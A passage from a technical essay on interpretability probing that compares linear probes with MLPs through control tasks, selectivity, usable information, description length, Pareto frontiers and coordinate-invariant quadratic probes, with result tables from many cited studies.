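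The MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's was negative on average, both for a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and for its lexeme (the base form, such as "walk" for "walked"). Li and Subramani take negative values as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. But the difference is negative whenever the MLP gains more on random labels than on real ones, even if its gain on the real ones is genuine. On ELMo's dependency edges, for example, the untuned one-layer MLP gained 3.3 points on real edges in unseen sentences and 10.6 points on random labels, so the difference was −7.3.

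Both probes had selectivity close to zero on lexemes, which Li and Subramani attribute mostly to surface correlations. Low selectivity is hard to avoid on this task because a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task is close to a lookup, like the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity more broadly, arguing that memorization is part of knowing a language, so a good probe should not be penalized for it.

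### Are the random labels in the activations after all?

The argument for control tasks depends on the assumption that the activations contain nothing about the random labels, so any success in predicting them is due to the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, using both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. The prompting method keeps the model frozen, puts trained vectors before the input, and has the model output the label.

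| Method | Real tags, trained | Control, trained | Real tags, random weights | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the weights were random, though it should have been about the same on both networks if the probe alone were responsible for it. The two kinds of check also gave conflicting results for prompting, which was the least selective method on the control task but learned almost nothing from the random network, where always guessing the most common tag gives 12.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

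Hewitt and Liang's account allows for this. The network encodes which word it is processing, and a probe needs that information to look up the word's control label. The network can't have encoded the labels themselves, since they were drawn at random without reference to it. The linear probe's control accuracy fell from 71.2% on ELMo's first layer to 65.2% on its second, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. The same explanation fits GPT-2 if random weights also make word identity harder to read.

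Control accuracy thus reflects both how easily a probe can identify the word and how many labels it can store. Researchers can separate the two by giving both probes the same activations, as Hewitt and Liang did. Li and colleagues instead gave their logistic regression only GPT-2's last layer and their MLP a learned mixture of all the layers, so the 4.5-point difference between the two probes on the real tags is poor evidence of nonlinear structure.

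The linear probe also reached 71.2% accuracy on the control task, so even a linear probe can memorize a great deal. If each word had its own direction in the activations, a linear probe could build the random labels from these directions, just as it could build latitude from a separate direction for each country. Using a linear probe therefore doesn't by itself rule out a lookup.

### Control tasks for other kinds of data

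Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Researchers have since adapted the design by asking what a probe could memorize in their own data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) probes for statistics about pairs and triples of neighboring tokens, so its control task gives each pair or triple its own random label. The paper also uses selectivity to measure linear decodability. This can mislead, because a linear probe that scores 95% on both the real and the control labels has zero selectivity even though it predicts the property very well.

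A probe trained on activations from a chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering, can memorize positions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from such chains and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labeled each activation by whether the resulting answer was correct, and trained linear probes to predict this label. Activations from early in the chain lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain.

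They built two controls against this. The first gives all activations at the same position in the chain one fixed random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but which question succeeds becomes random, so the probe can learn only the success rates. These are the average AUROC values over 25 reasoning tasks:

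| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position therefore explains only a small part of the probes' success. The second control is better evidence for this because it tests the shortcut the researchers were worried about. The first control better measures how much a probe can memorize, and would be more useful for comparing a linear probe with an MLP, a comparison Mehrafarin and Konstas did not make.

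Some control tasks don't measure memorization. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained networks on sequence problems such as parity, which asks whether a count is odd or even. Its control task shuffled whole series of labels between sequences. Probes on the parity task reached at least 99.97% accuracy with the real labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% with the shuffled ones. But if the test sequences are new, a probe can't have memorized their shuffled labels, so even an enormous MLP would score about 50%. The large selectivity confirms that the real labels are predictable from the activations, but it is little evidence about the probe's capacity.

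### Unseen words and untrained networks

A more direct protection against memorizing words is to keep the test words out of the training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in a word, uses this split with a linear probe and argues that the combination makes a control task unnecessary.

In the largest comparison of linear and MLP probes on grammar, *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) also kept the training and test words separate. They set up 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as predicting the case of Finnish nouns, each with 2,000 training and 200 test sentences. They probed the language models mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa with a small MLP of 50 hidden units, and also tried two linear probes and two larger MLPs. Averaged over all tasks, each alternative differed from the small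 MLP by less than 0.25 points.

With 200 test sentences, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences are hard to detect on a single task. Averaging over 247 independent tasks reduces the standard error to roughly 0.13 points. The study is therefore good evidence that MLPs of this size, trained on 2,000 examples, have no sizable advantage on average. They could still do better on some tasks if they do worse on others.

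Testing on new words doesn't remove every shortcut. A probe that learns that "-ed" marks the past tense can apply this to verbs it has never seen. It would also have high selectivity, because a rule about endings is useless for random labels. The probe may therefore only be detecting the word's spelling, although Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". For this reason, researchers also compare their results with a probe trained on surface features, such as letters and word counts, or on a network with random weights. The random network shows what the probe can do without anything learned in the original network's training.

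Acs and colleagues' probes averaged 90.4% on mBERT and 91.8% on XLM-RoBERTa. On copies of these models with entirely random weights, they averaged 67.0% and 70.1%, well above the 41.0% that comes from always guessing the most common answer. A small network trained from scratch on the letters of the sentence reached 85.0%. Much of what the probes predicted was therefore available from spelling, and the language models' own contribution is closer to the roughly 6-point gain over this network than to the 50-point gain over guessing.

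Researchers can also apply these baselines to the difference between two probes, not just to each score. Hewitt and Liang ran their probes on a baseline that kept ELMo's trained word vectors but processed them with an untrained recurrent network. They report these accuracies, in which the first-layer figures for edges differ slightly from those given earlier:

| Activations | Tags, linear | Tags, MLP | Edges, bilinear | Edges, MLP |
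|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 97.1 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 97.3 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 97.0 | 84.5 | 89.5 |

The MLP's advantage was largest on the untrained network, at 0.8 points on tags and 6.6 on edges. An MLP can therefore outscore a simpler probe even when the network has learned no nonlinear structure. On tags, the MLP beat the linear probe on the untrained network but only matched it on ELMo's first layer, which is some evidence that training made the tags easier to read linearly. However, all the tag scores are close to 97%, which leaves little room for any difference.

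*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* ran both probes on a surface baseline. The study trained probes to name the spatial relation in a caption, then replaced the relation, for example "on" with "beneath", and counted how often the probes named the new one. These are the scores after subtracting chance, for the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions:

| Input to the probe | Linear | MLP |
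|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| CLIP, last layer | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

The MLP's advantage at layer 2 is weaker evidence of nonlinear structure than it seems. The MLP scored almost the same on plain word counts, so its layer 2 score may reflect only which words the caption contains. On the word counts, it scored 0.14 lower than the linear probe, so it may also have missed something in CLIP's last layer, where the two probes' scores were close.

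## Information that is present and information that is easy to extract

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a probe reads the answer from the activations or learns the task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel, Valvoda and four colleagues, rejects this distinction and recommends the best-scoring probe, however complex it is. On that view, researchers would compare a linear probe with an MLP only to decide which to keep. Others replied that the important question is how easily a probe can extract the information, and they developed several ways to measure this. Two equally accurate probes can score the same on one of these measures and very differently on another.

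### The case for the best-scoring probe

The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A yes/no label has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. H(y | h) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the activation h and makes the best possible use of it. The mutual information between label and activation is the reduction in uncertainty:

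I(y; h) = H(y) − H(y | h)

The argument then goes:

1. Probing asks how much the activations reveal about a label, and mutual information measures this.
2. Nobody can compute H(y | h) directly, but a probe provides an upper limit for it. The limit is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.
3. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest limit, so researchers should prefer it even if it is complex.
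4. The network computes its activations from the sentence, and no computation can add information about the label. This is the data-processing inequality, I(y; f(x)) ≤ I(y; x).
5. If every word in every sentence gets a different activation, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the activation. The activation then contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

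The assumption in step 5 is mild, since two different sentences are very unlikely to produce exactly the same list of real numbers. But the conclusion is a problem for probing, because a perfect probe would measure how well a sentence determines its grammatical labels. That is a fact about language, so the result would be the same for almost any network, including one with random weights.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by splitting the cross-entropy into parts:

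cross-entropy = H(y) − I(y; h) + D

Here D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only if they match. A low cross-entropy can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. Two probes on the same activations share the first two terms, so if their cross-entropies are equal, their values of D are too. Both are then equally far from the best possible prediction, but that distance could be zero or large.

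Even a carefully tuned MLP can miss a sizable amount of the information present in activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's vectors, since by step 5 they also determine the word. Yet in six of eleven languages, the best of 50 MLPs had a lower cross-entropy on fastText. In Turkish, the cross-entropy was 0.23 bits on fastText and 0.36 on BERT, so the best MLP on BERT fell at least 0.13 bits short of what was possible. If a linear probe had also scored 0.36 on BERT, the tie would not have revealed this shortfall.

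The paper concludes that researchers need a precise definition of ease of extraction but does not offer one. It also warns that counting a probe's layers is not enough, because an MLP with one sufficiently large hidden layer can represent any function.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition. They illustrate the problem with an intercepted message. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

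- H_V(y | h) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach when it sees h.
- H_V(y) is the lowest that any predictor in V can reach without seeing h.
- The usable information is I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information equals R² times the variance of the label, up to a choice of units. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² scores were therefore estimates of usable information.

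The earlier XOR example, in which a probe must predict whether tense and number features differ, shows how the measures come apart. Suppose the four combinations are equally common, and a later layer adds the product x₁x₂ to the activation:

| Activation | Mutual information | Usable by linear probes | Usable by MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

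The later layer added no information but made 1 bit usable by linear probes. Computation can therefore increase usable information, even though it cannot increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, compares this to word embeddings being easier to learn from than raw word sequences.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at predicting whether a stone was black or white, but reached 99% when predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other, but the conversion is an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute.

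If a linear probe and an MLP have both reached the lowest population cross-entropy their families allow, a tie means that the two families can use the same amount of information. The activations may still contain information that neither family can use. For example, both probes would tie on a well-encrypted message because neither could extract any information about its contents.

Two probes with equal accuracy can differ in how much usable information they extract. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) probed multilingual BERT for 29 combinations of language and grammatical property, using random subsets of the 768 entries in its activation vectors. With 500 entries, a linear probe and a Gaussian probe both averaged 88% accuracy. The Gaussian probe fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and can draw curved boundaries between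 them. But the linear probe removed 59% of the uncertainty about the label, while the Gaussian probe scored about −41,000% on the same measure. The Gaussian probe put so much probability on its wrong answers that ignoring the activations would have given a far better score.

The same study compared linear probes with MLPs on a selection of these properties. With 100 entries, the linear probe removed 35% of the uncertainty and a one-layer MLP removed 43%; with 500 entries, they removed 74% and 80%. Stańczak and colleagues call the advantage modest. Part of it may come from the probing setup rather than from nonlinear structure in BERT. Each probe had to work with any subset of entries, with the missing ones set to zero, and an MLP can adjust its weighting to the entries present, while a linear probe always uses the same weights.

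Averages can also hide differences between examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of usable information defined for single examples. Its value is negative when the predictor would have done better without the input. Comparing two probes with this measure would show whether they succeed on the same inputs, as Hewitt and Liang's comparison of mistakes did for ELMo.

### Description length

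Usable information is defined by the best probe in a family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort in the score. They imagine Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability q to a label, Alice can use it to send that label in −log₂ q bits, so more likely labels take fewer bits.

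In the online version, they divide the n examples into blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next block, and repeat. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

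where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. A probe that learns from few examples saves bits early on and gets a shorter code.

Suppose there are 1,600 yes/no labels, and a linear probe and an MLP have these hypothetical costs:

| Labels sent | Linear, bits per label | Linear, total | MLP, bits per label | MLP, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.90 | 90 |
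| 201 to 400 | 0.35 | 70 | 0.60 | 120 |
| 401 to 800 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.35 | 140 |
| 801 to 1,600 | 0.20 | 160 | 0.20 | 160 |
| All | | 480 | | 610 |

The probes trained on 800 examples have the same cross-entropy, so they would tie in a standard comparison. The MLP's code is 130 bits longer because the MLP learned more slowly. The linear probe's shorter code is some evidence that the property is easy to read linearly, which the tie in the last block doesn't show.

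Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags and random control labels. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, 96.3% to 93.7%. But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. The results for the next layer allow a comparison of different probes:

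| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Accuracy, real tags | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, control labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 97.7 | 88 | 477 |
| 1 | 50 | 97.6 | 90 | 790 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 97.5 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 50 | 97.6 | 93 | 781 |

All four probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the longest code was 9% longer than the shortest, a small difference compared with the one between real and random labels. Voita and Titov did not test a linear probe, so their results don't show how much its code would have differed from an MLP's.

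They also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe itself along with the labels:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σ log₂ p(y | h)

The first term is the code length of the weights, which measures how far their distribution after training, β, is from a distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. The second is the average code length of the labels under weights drawn from β. The training method removes units that add more bits to the weights than they save on the labels. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags but 272 and 260 for the random labels. An MLP that matches a linear probe's accuracy may therefore have learned a function much simpler than its size suggests.

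The variational and online codes mostly agreed, but they disagreed when Voita and Titov probed ELMo's top layer for coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). The variational code was slightly shorter for a network with random weights (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits) than for the random one (65).

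Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use a closely related score to choose between linear probes and MLPs. Their score is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe family gives to all the observed labels when averaged over its possible weights θ:

p(labels | activations, family) = ∫ p(labels | activations, θ) p(θ) dθ

A family of probes gives the labels a low probability if it is too simple or if it spreads its probability over too many other labelings. Across 28 tasks, linear probes were sufficient on random representations, but an MLP was sometimes the better choice on BERT's representations. Immer and colleagues conclude that researchers wrongly equate linear probes with ease of extraction. A linear probe can overfit, and an MLP can be the simplest model that explains the data well.

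The evidence and the variational code both depend on the distribution over weights that researchers choose in advance. A different choice can favor a different probe, so a ranking of probes is more convincing if it holds for several choices.

### How the ranking changes with more data

Suppose that in the hypothetical example, more data lowers the MLP's code length to 0.10 bits per label while the linear probe's stays at 0.20. The MLP then makes up its 130-bit deficit over the next 1,300 labels, and its total code is shorter from about 2,900 labels on. The probes tied after 800 examples only because their learning curves crossed there.

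Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object to description length for this reason. They propose that researchers first decide what loss ε counts as solving the task. Let L(n) be the expected loss of a probe trained on n examples. They define

- surplus description length as Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε), the total loss above ε during learning
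- ε-sample complexity as the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε.

In the example with ε = 0.25, the linear probe reaches the target after 400 examples with a surplus of 120 bits, and the MLP reaches it after 800 examples with a surplus of 250 bits. With ε = 0.15, the MLP's surplus is 370 bits, but the linear probe never reaches the target, so its surplus is infinite. Which probe has the advantage depends on how accurate a prediction the researcher wants. Probes that score equally at one dataset size can still differ on either measure.

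Whitney and colleagues showed that rankings do change in practice. They compared three representations of images of handwritten digits:

| Representation | Loss, 60 examples | Loss, 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder trained on digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

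The autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, fell from first place to last. In part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, the lowest layer had the shortest code with 461 examples, but with 474,838 examples its code was 76% longer than that of the layer above.

These experiments varied the representation, not the type of probe, so they aren't direct evidence that the ranking of linear probes and MLPs changes with dataset size. But a theoretical example from the same paper suggests how it could. The label is the parity of certain bits in a string, meaning whether an odd number of them are ones. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α, and the other is the string itself. A learner using the noisy copy reaches an accuracy of 1 − α immediately and never improves. A learner using the string can reach perfect accuracy, but only after seeing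 enough examples to work out which bits matter. If an activation contained both, a linear probe would rely on the noisy copy and, for a parity of many bits, stay close to 1 − α. A suitable nonlinear learner would score about the same on small datasets and reach 100% with enough data.

### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) consider a probe's accuracy and complexity together. Three of the four had worked on the mutual-information argument, and they now agree that choosing probes by accuracy alone reveals nothing about the representation. Choosing by simplicity alone also fails. The simplest probes do best on a one-hot representation (all zeros except for a single 1 that marks the word), because in easy tasks such as part-of-speech tagging the word itself is the best clue.

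They therefore train many probes and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex. To summarize a whole frontier, they measure the area beneath it, up to a fixed maximum complexity. For linear probes, they vary complexity by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss + λ (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ's are the singular values of the weight matrix W, which measure how strongly W scales different directions in the activation. This penalty doesn't put linear probes and MLPs on a common scale, so Pimentel and colleagues also measure how well a probe can fit its training data after they shuffle the labels.

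Control accuracy can serve as a rough substitute for this second measure in Hewitt and Liang's results on ELMo. With that substitution, linear probes make up nearly the whole frontier on part-of-speech tags, but on dependency edges two-layer MLPs extend it 2.9 points beyond the best bilinear probe.

When two probes have equal accuracy, the simpler one is the better choice. But this compares only one probe from each family, and the accuracy the two families can reach may still differ at other levels of complexity. An easy task may also hide differences between probes, as it can between representations. Pimentel and colleagues found little difference between BERT and representations without context on part-of-speech labeling, but a wide gap on parsing whole sentences.

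### Probes that learn the task from neighboring words

All these measures compare how easily probes can predict a label. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that a probe might predict a grammatical label easily even if the network had never inferred the grammar, because the probe could learn the label from activations that record which words are nearby. "Linear context" here means the words to the left and right, not a linear function.

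Researchers trained MLPs with 64 hidden units to identify a word's neighbors from its activation alone, choosing among 8,282 words, to test whether activations contain this information. On BERT's best layers, the probes identified the next word 62% of the time and the previous word 51% of the time. For words three places away, accuracy was still 15%. On BERT's input layer, accuracy ranged from 6 to 12%.

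Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a study claiming to find grammatical structure should rule out the possibility that the probe infers it from neighboring words, and that restricting the probe doesn't rule this out. A linear probe that can detect "the" to the left of a word can raise the score for "noun" without the network having marked the word as a noun. If the clues from neighboring words add up, an MLP probe does no better than a linear one. However, the probes that identified neighboring words were MLPs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this information a linear probe can extract.

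Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested whether restricted probes favor representations with more grammatical structure. When predicting the type of relation between two words, probes on BERT's input layer did better with up to 1,024 training examples, and probes on the middle layer did better only with more. If the middle layer made grammatical relations easy to extract, its advantage should instead have been greatest with little data. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the input layer represents individual words more clearly, so a probe can quickly learn simple rules, such as that "the" is a determiner.

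A probe's learning speed can change even when the information stays the same. ELMo's word vectors have half as many entries as its next layer, and probes on the word vectors did worse at every dataset size. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each vector to a copy of itself, probes on the doubled vectors outperformed those on the next layer with up to 2,048 examples. With all the data, the doubled and original vectors scored almost the same, 72.9% and 72.7%, while the next layer reached 85.7%. The early improvement probably occurred because each entry had two weights, so every training step could change the prediction more. A difference in learning speed between a linear probe and an MLP may likewise come from their training settings.

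## Structure that the nonlinear probe could not find

An MLP can score the same as a linear probe even when the best nonlinear predictor would beat the best linear one across the whole population, if the MLP misses the structure that would have raised its score. The probe family may be unable to represent that structure, or training may fail to find it. Researchers may have removed it before probing, for example by averaging over tokens. They may also have coded the label in a way that makes a simple structure look complicated.

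### One direction, two features

Suppose a network uses a single direction to store both whether a text mentions food and whether it mentions a country. Let z be the activation's position along this direction, and let these four values be equally common:

| z | Mentions food? | Mentions a country? |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | no |
| −1 | no | yes |
| +1 | yes | yes |
| +3 | yes | no |

The sign of z gives the answer for food, so a linear probe classifies food perfectly. The answer for countries depends on how far z is from zero. A linear probe fitted for countries gives z a weight of zero, because z averages zero whether or not the text mentions a country. A probe that can square z separates the classes with the score 5 − z², which is 4 for texts that mention a country and −4 for the others.

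An MLP can do the same with two hidden units, since 2 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals 2 − |z|. With one hidden unit it can't, because its output is flat on one side of a bend and a sloped line on the other, so it can only rise or only fall as z increases. The best one-unit MLP and the best linear rule each get three of the four values right. The two probes would tie, even though a second hidden unit would let the MLP get all four right.

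Researchers use far more than two hidden units, but any fixed family of probes has similar limits. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* placed points evenly around a circle and gave neighboring points opposite labels. With six points, linear and quadratic probes did no better than chance, while a probe with cubic terms classified at least 98% of new points correctly. A researcher who tried only the linear and quadratic probes would have found equal scores and no sign of the structure.

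A family can also have the wrong shape. Consider a probe that uses each entry of the activation and its square, but no products of different entries. It fails on the earlier XOR example, where the entries x₁ and x₂ are +1 or −1 and the probe must predict whether they differ, because both squares always equal 1. Now rotate the activations by 45 degrees, so that the entries become

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

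Then v² − u² = −2x₁x₂, which is positive exactly when the features differ, so the same kind of probe classifies perfectly. The rotation didn't change the information in the activations. Whether this probe beats a linear one depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its features.

### Probes that do not depend on the coordinates

To avoid such accidents, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* derives probe families from a symmetry of networks. Suppose two networks give every possible output the same score on every input, and both compute these scores as weighted sums of their final activations. If the activations vary in all d dimensions and the output weights have full rank, the two sets of activations must be related by

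h* = Ah + t

where A is an invertible matrix and t a fixed vector. This is an affine change of coordinates. The networks behave identically, so their behavior gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates. A probe family should therefore work equally well in both, which means that if it contains f(h), it should also contain f(Ah + t).

To keep probes simple, the paper also requires the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. It proves that the only families meeting both requirements, apart from the one that always outputs zero, are the polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds all squares and pairwise products of entries.

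The case of a single entry x shows why. If the family contains f(x), it must contain every shifted copy f(x + t). Weighted sums of a finite list of functions can produce all the shifted copies only if f is built from polynomials and exponentials (including sines and cosines). But the family must also contain every stretched copy. Stretching eˣ gives e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and none of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list can produce them all and only polynomials are left.

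Replacing h with Ah + t in an MLP gives another MLP with the same number of hidden units and different weights, so the theorem does not show that MLPs depend on the coordinates. The second requirement excludes MLPs because adding two of them can produce a function that needs twice as many hidden units. The symmetry is exact only at the final layer, and according to the paper, the middle layers may have different symmetries.

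### Quadratic probes of rank 1

A full quadratic probe is rarely practical. With d = 4,096 it has about 8.4 million weights. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* therefore uses a much smaller one that multiplies just two weighted sums:

f(h) = α(u·h + u₀)(v·h + v₀) + w·h + w₀

This is a rank-1 quadratic probe, and with d = 4,096 it has 12,292 parameters. It can read whether two features differ if u picks out one feature and v the other. It can read the country feature if u and v are the same direction, which makes the product a square. An affine change of coordinates turns any rank-1 probe into another rank-1 probe. But the sum of two rank-1 probes is usually not rank 1, so these probes, like MLPs, don't form a linear space.

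The paper tested the probe on grammatical agreement in three Pythia language models. Each example combined a subject from one sentence with a verb from another, and the label was whether both had the same number, singular or plural. Thirty linear probes, trained beforehand on properties such as part of speech, number and tense, gave each word 30 scores. The paper then trained a linear and a rank-1 probe on the resulting 60 scores. For comparison, it trained two probes directly on the activations of both words. One was linear, and the other also multiplied each entry of the subject's activation by the matching entry of the verb's. In a harder version of the task, the label was the XOR of agreement and whether the verb was in the past tense. These are the AUROC values:

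| Task | Model | Activations, linear | Activations, matching products | Scores, linear | Scores, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 70M | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.733 | 0.901 |
| Agreement | 160M | 0.639 | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.930 |
| Agreement | 410M | 0.636 | 0.723 | 0.755 | 0.955 |
| Agreement XOR past | 70M | 0.609 | 0.598 | 0.635 | 0.798 |
| Agreement XOR past | 160M | 0.583 | 0.598 | 0.612 | 0.800 |
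| Agreement XOR past | 410M | 0.579 | 0.604 | 0.614 | 0.803 |

On agreement, the rank-1 probe beat the linear probe trained on the same scores by 16.8 to 20.0 points. A full quadratic probe trained on those scores performed better than the linear probe but worse than the rank-1 probe, because it had enough parameters to memorize much of its training data.

On the harder task, the linear and nonlinear probes scored about the same even though the activations contained nonlinear structure. On the 70M model, the linear probe on the activations scored 0.609 and the probe with products scored 0.598. A rank-1 probe on the 60 scores reached 0.798. Because those scores are weighted sums of the activations, it is also a rank-1 probe on the activations, so a quadratic probe could have reached at least 0.798 on the same activations. The probe with products may have missed this structure because it only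 multiplied matching entries, which is another family that depends on the coordinates. The rank-1 probe also had an advantage in training, since the 30 earlier probes had already learned from labels for number and tense.

The gains on agreement show that a suitable probe can find a product of two linearly readable features where less suitable probes largely miss it. They are not evidence that Pythia represents agreement nonlinearly. The subject and verb came from different sentences, so the network never processed them together and had no agreement to represent, and the rank-1 probe did the comparison.

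Quadratic terms did not improve accuracy when the property was a single word's grammatical number. On the 70M model, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 91.9%, and a full quadratic probe had 91.7%.

### Training that falls short

A nonlinear probe can do worse than a linear one because training fails to find the right function, even when the probe could represent it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) used probes to detect whether an AI agent had read text with malicious instructions hidden in it. It compared linear probes, MLPs and MLPs with a shortcut connection, all trained for ten passes through the data at the same learning rate. On held-out data, the linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.964, while the MLPs with a shortcut averaged 0.897 and one of them reached only 0.810.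 The paper concludes that extra nonlinear capacity doesn't help in this setting, but a drop this large more likely reflects the shared learning rate and training length than what the activations contain.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* provides a way to isolate training failures. It took 29-dimensional summaries of Pythia activations, applied 20 random affine changes of coordinates, and retrained each probe after every change:

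| Probe | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation across coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.969 | 0.001 |
| Rank-1 quadratic | 0.985 | 0.001 |
| Full quadratic | 0.985 | 0.004 |
| MLP with matched parameter count | 0.848 | 0.188 |

A change of coordinates turns any MLP into another of the same size, so the best possible MLP score is the same in all 20 coordinate systems. The large variation in scores must therefore come from training. A researcher who trained one MLP in one coordinate system could have found almost any result, including a tie with the linear probe.

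Training a probe several times from different starting points partly addresses this problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Their results varied widely between starting points, particularly for nonlinear probes.

The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that trains the probe, also affects the comparison. The research group EleutherAI compared linear probes on averaged activations with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. Attention probes with eight heads, or sets of token weights, always beat linear probes trained with the optimizer AdamW. Training the linear probes with L-BFGS instead improved them enough that the attention probes no longer always won. Part of the attention probes' apparent advantage had therefore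 come from poorly trained linear probes.

Too much regularization can hide nonlinear structure while leaving linear structure readable. Take the features x₁ and x₂ again, and train an MLP without hidden biases to minimize

average squared error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

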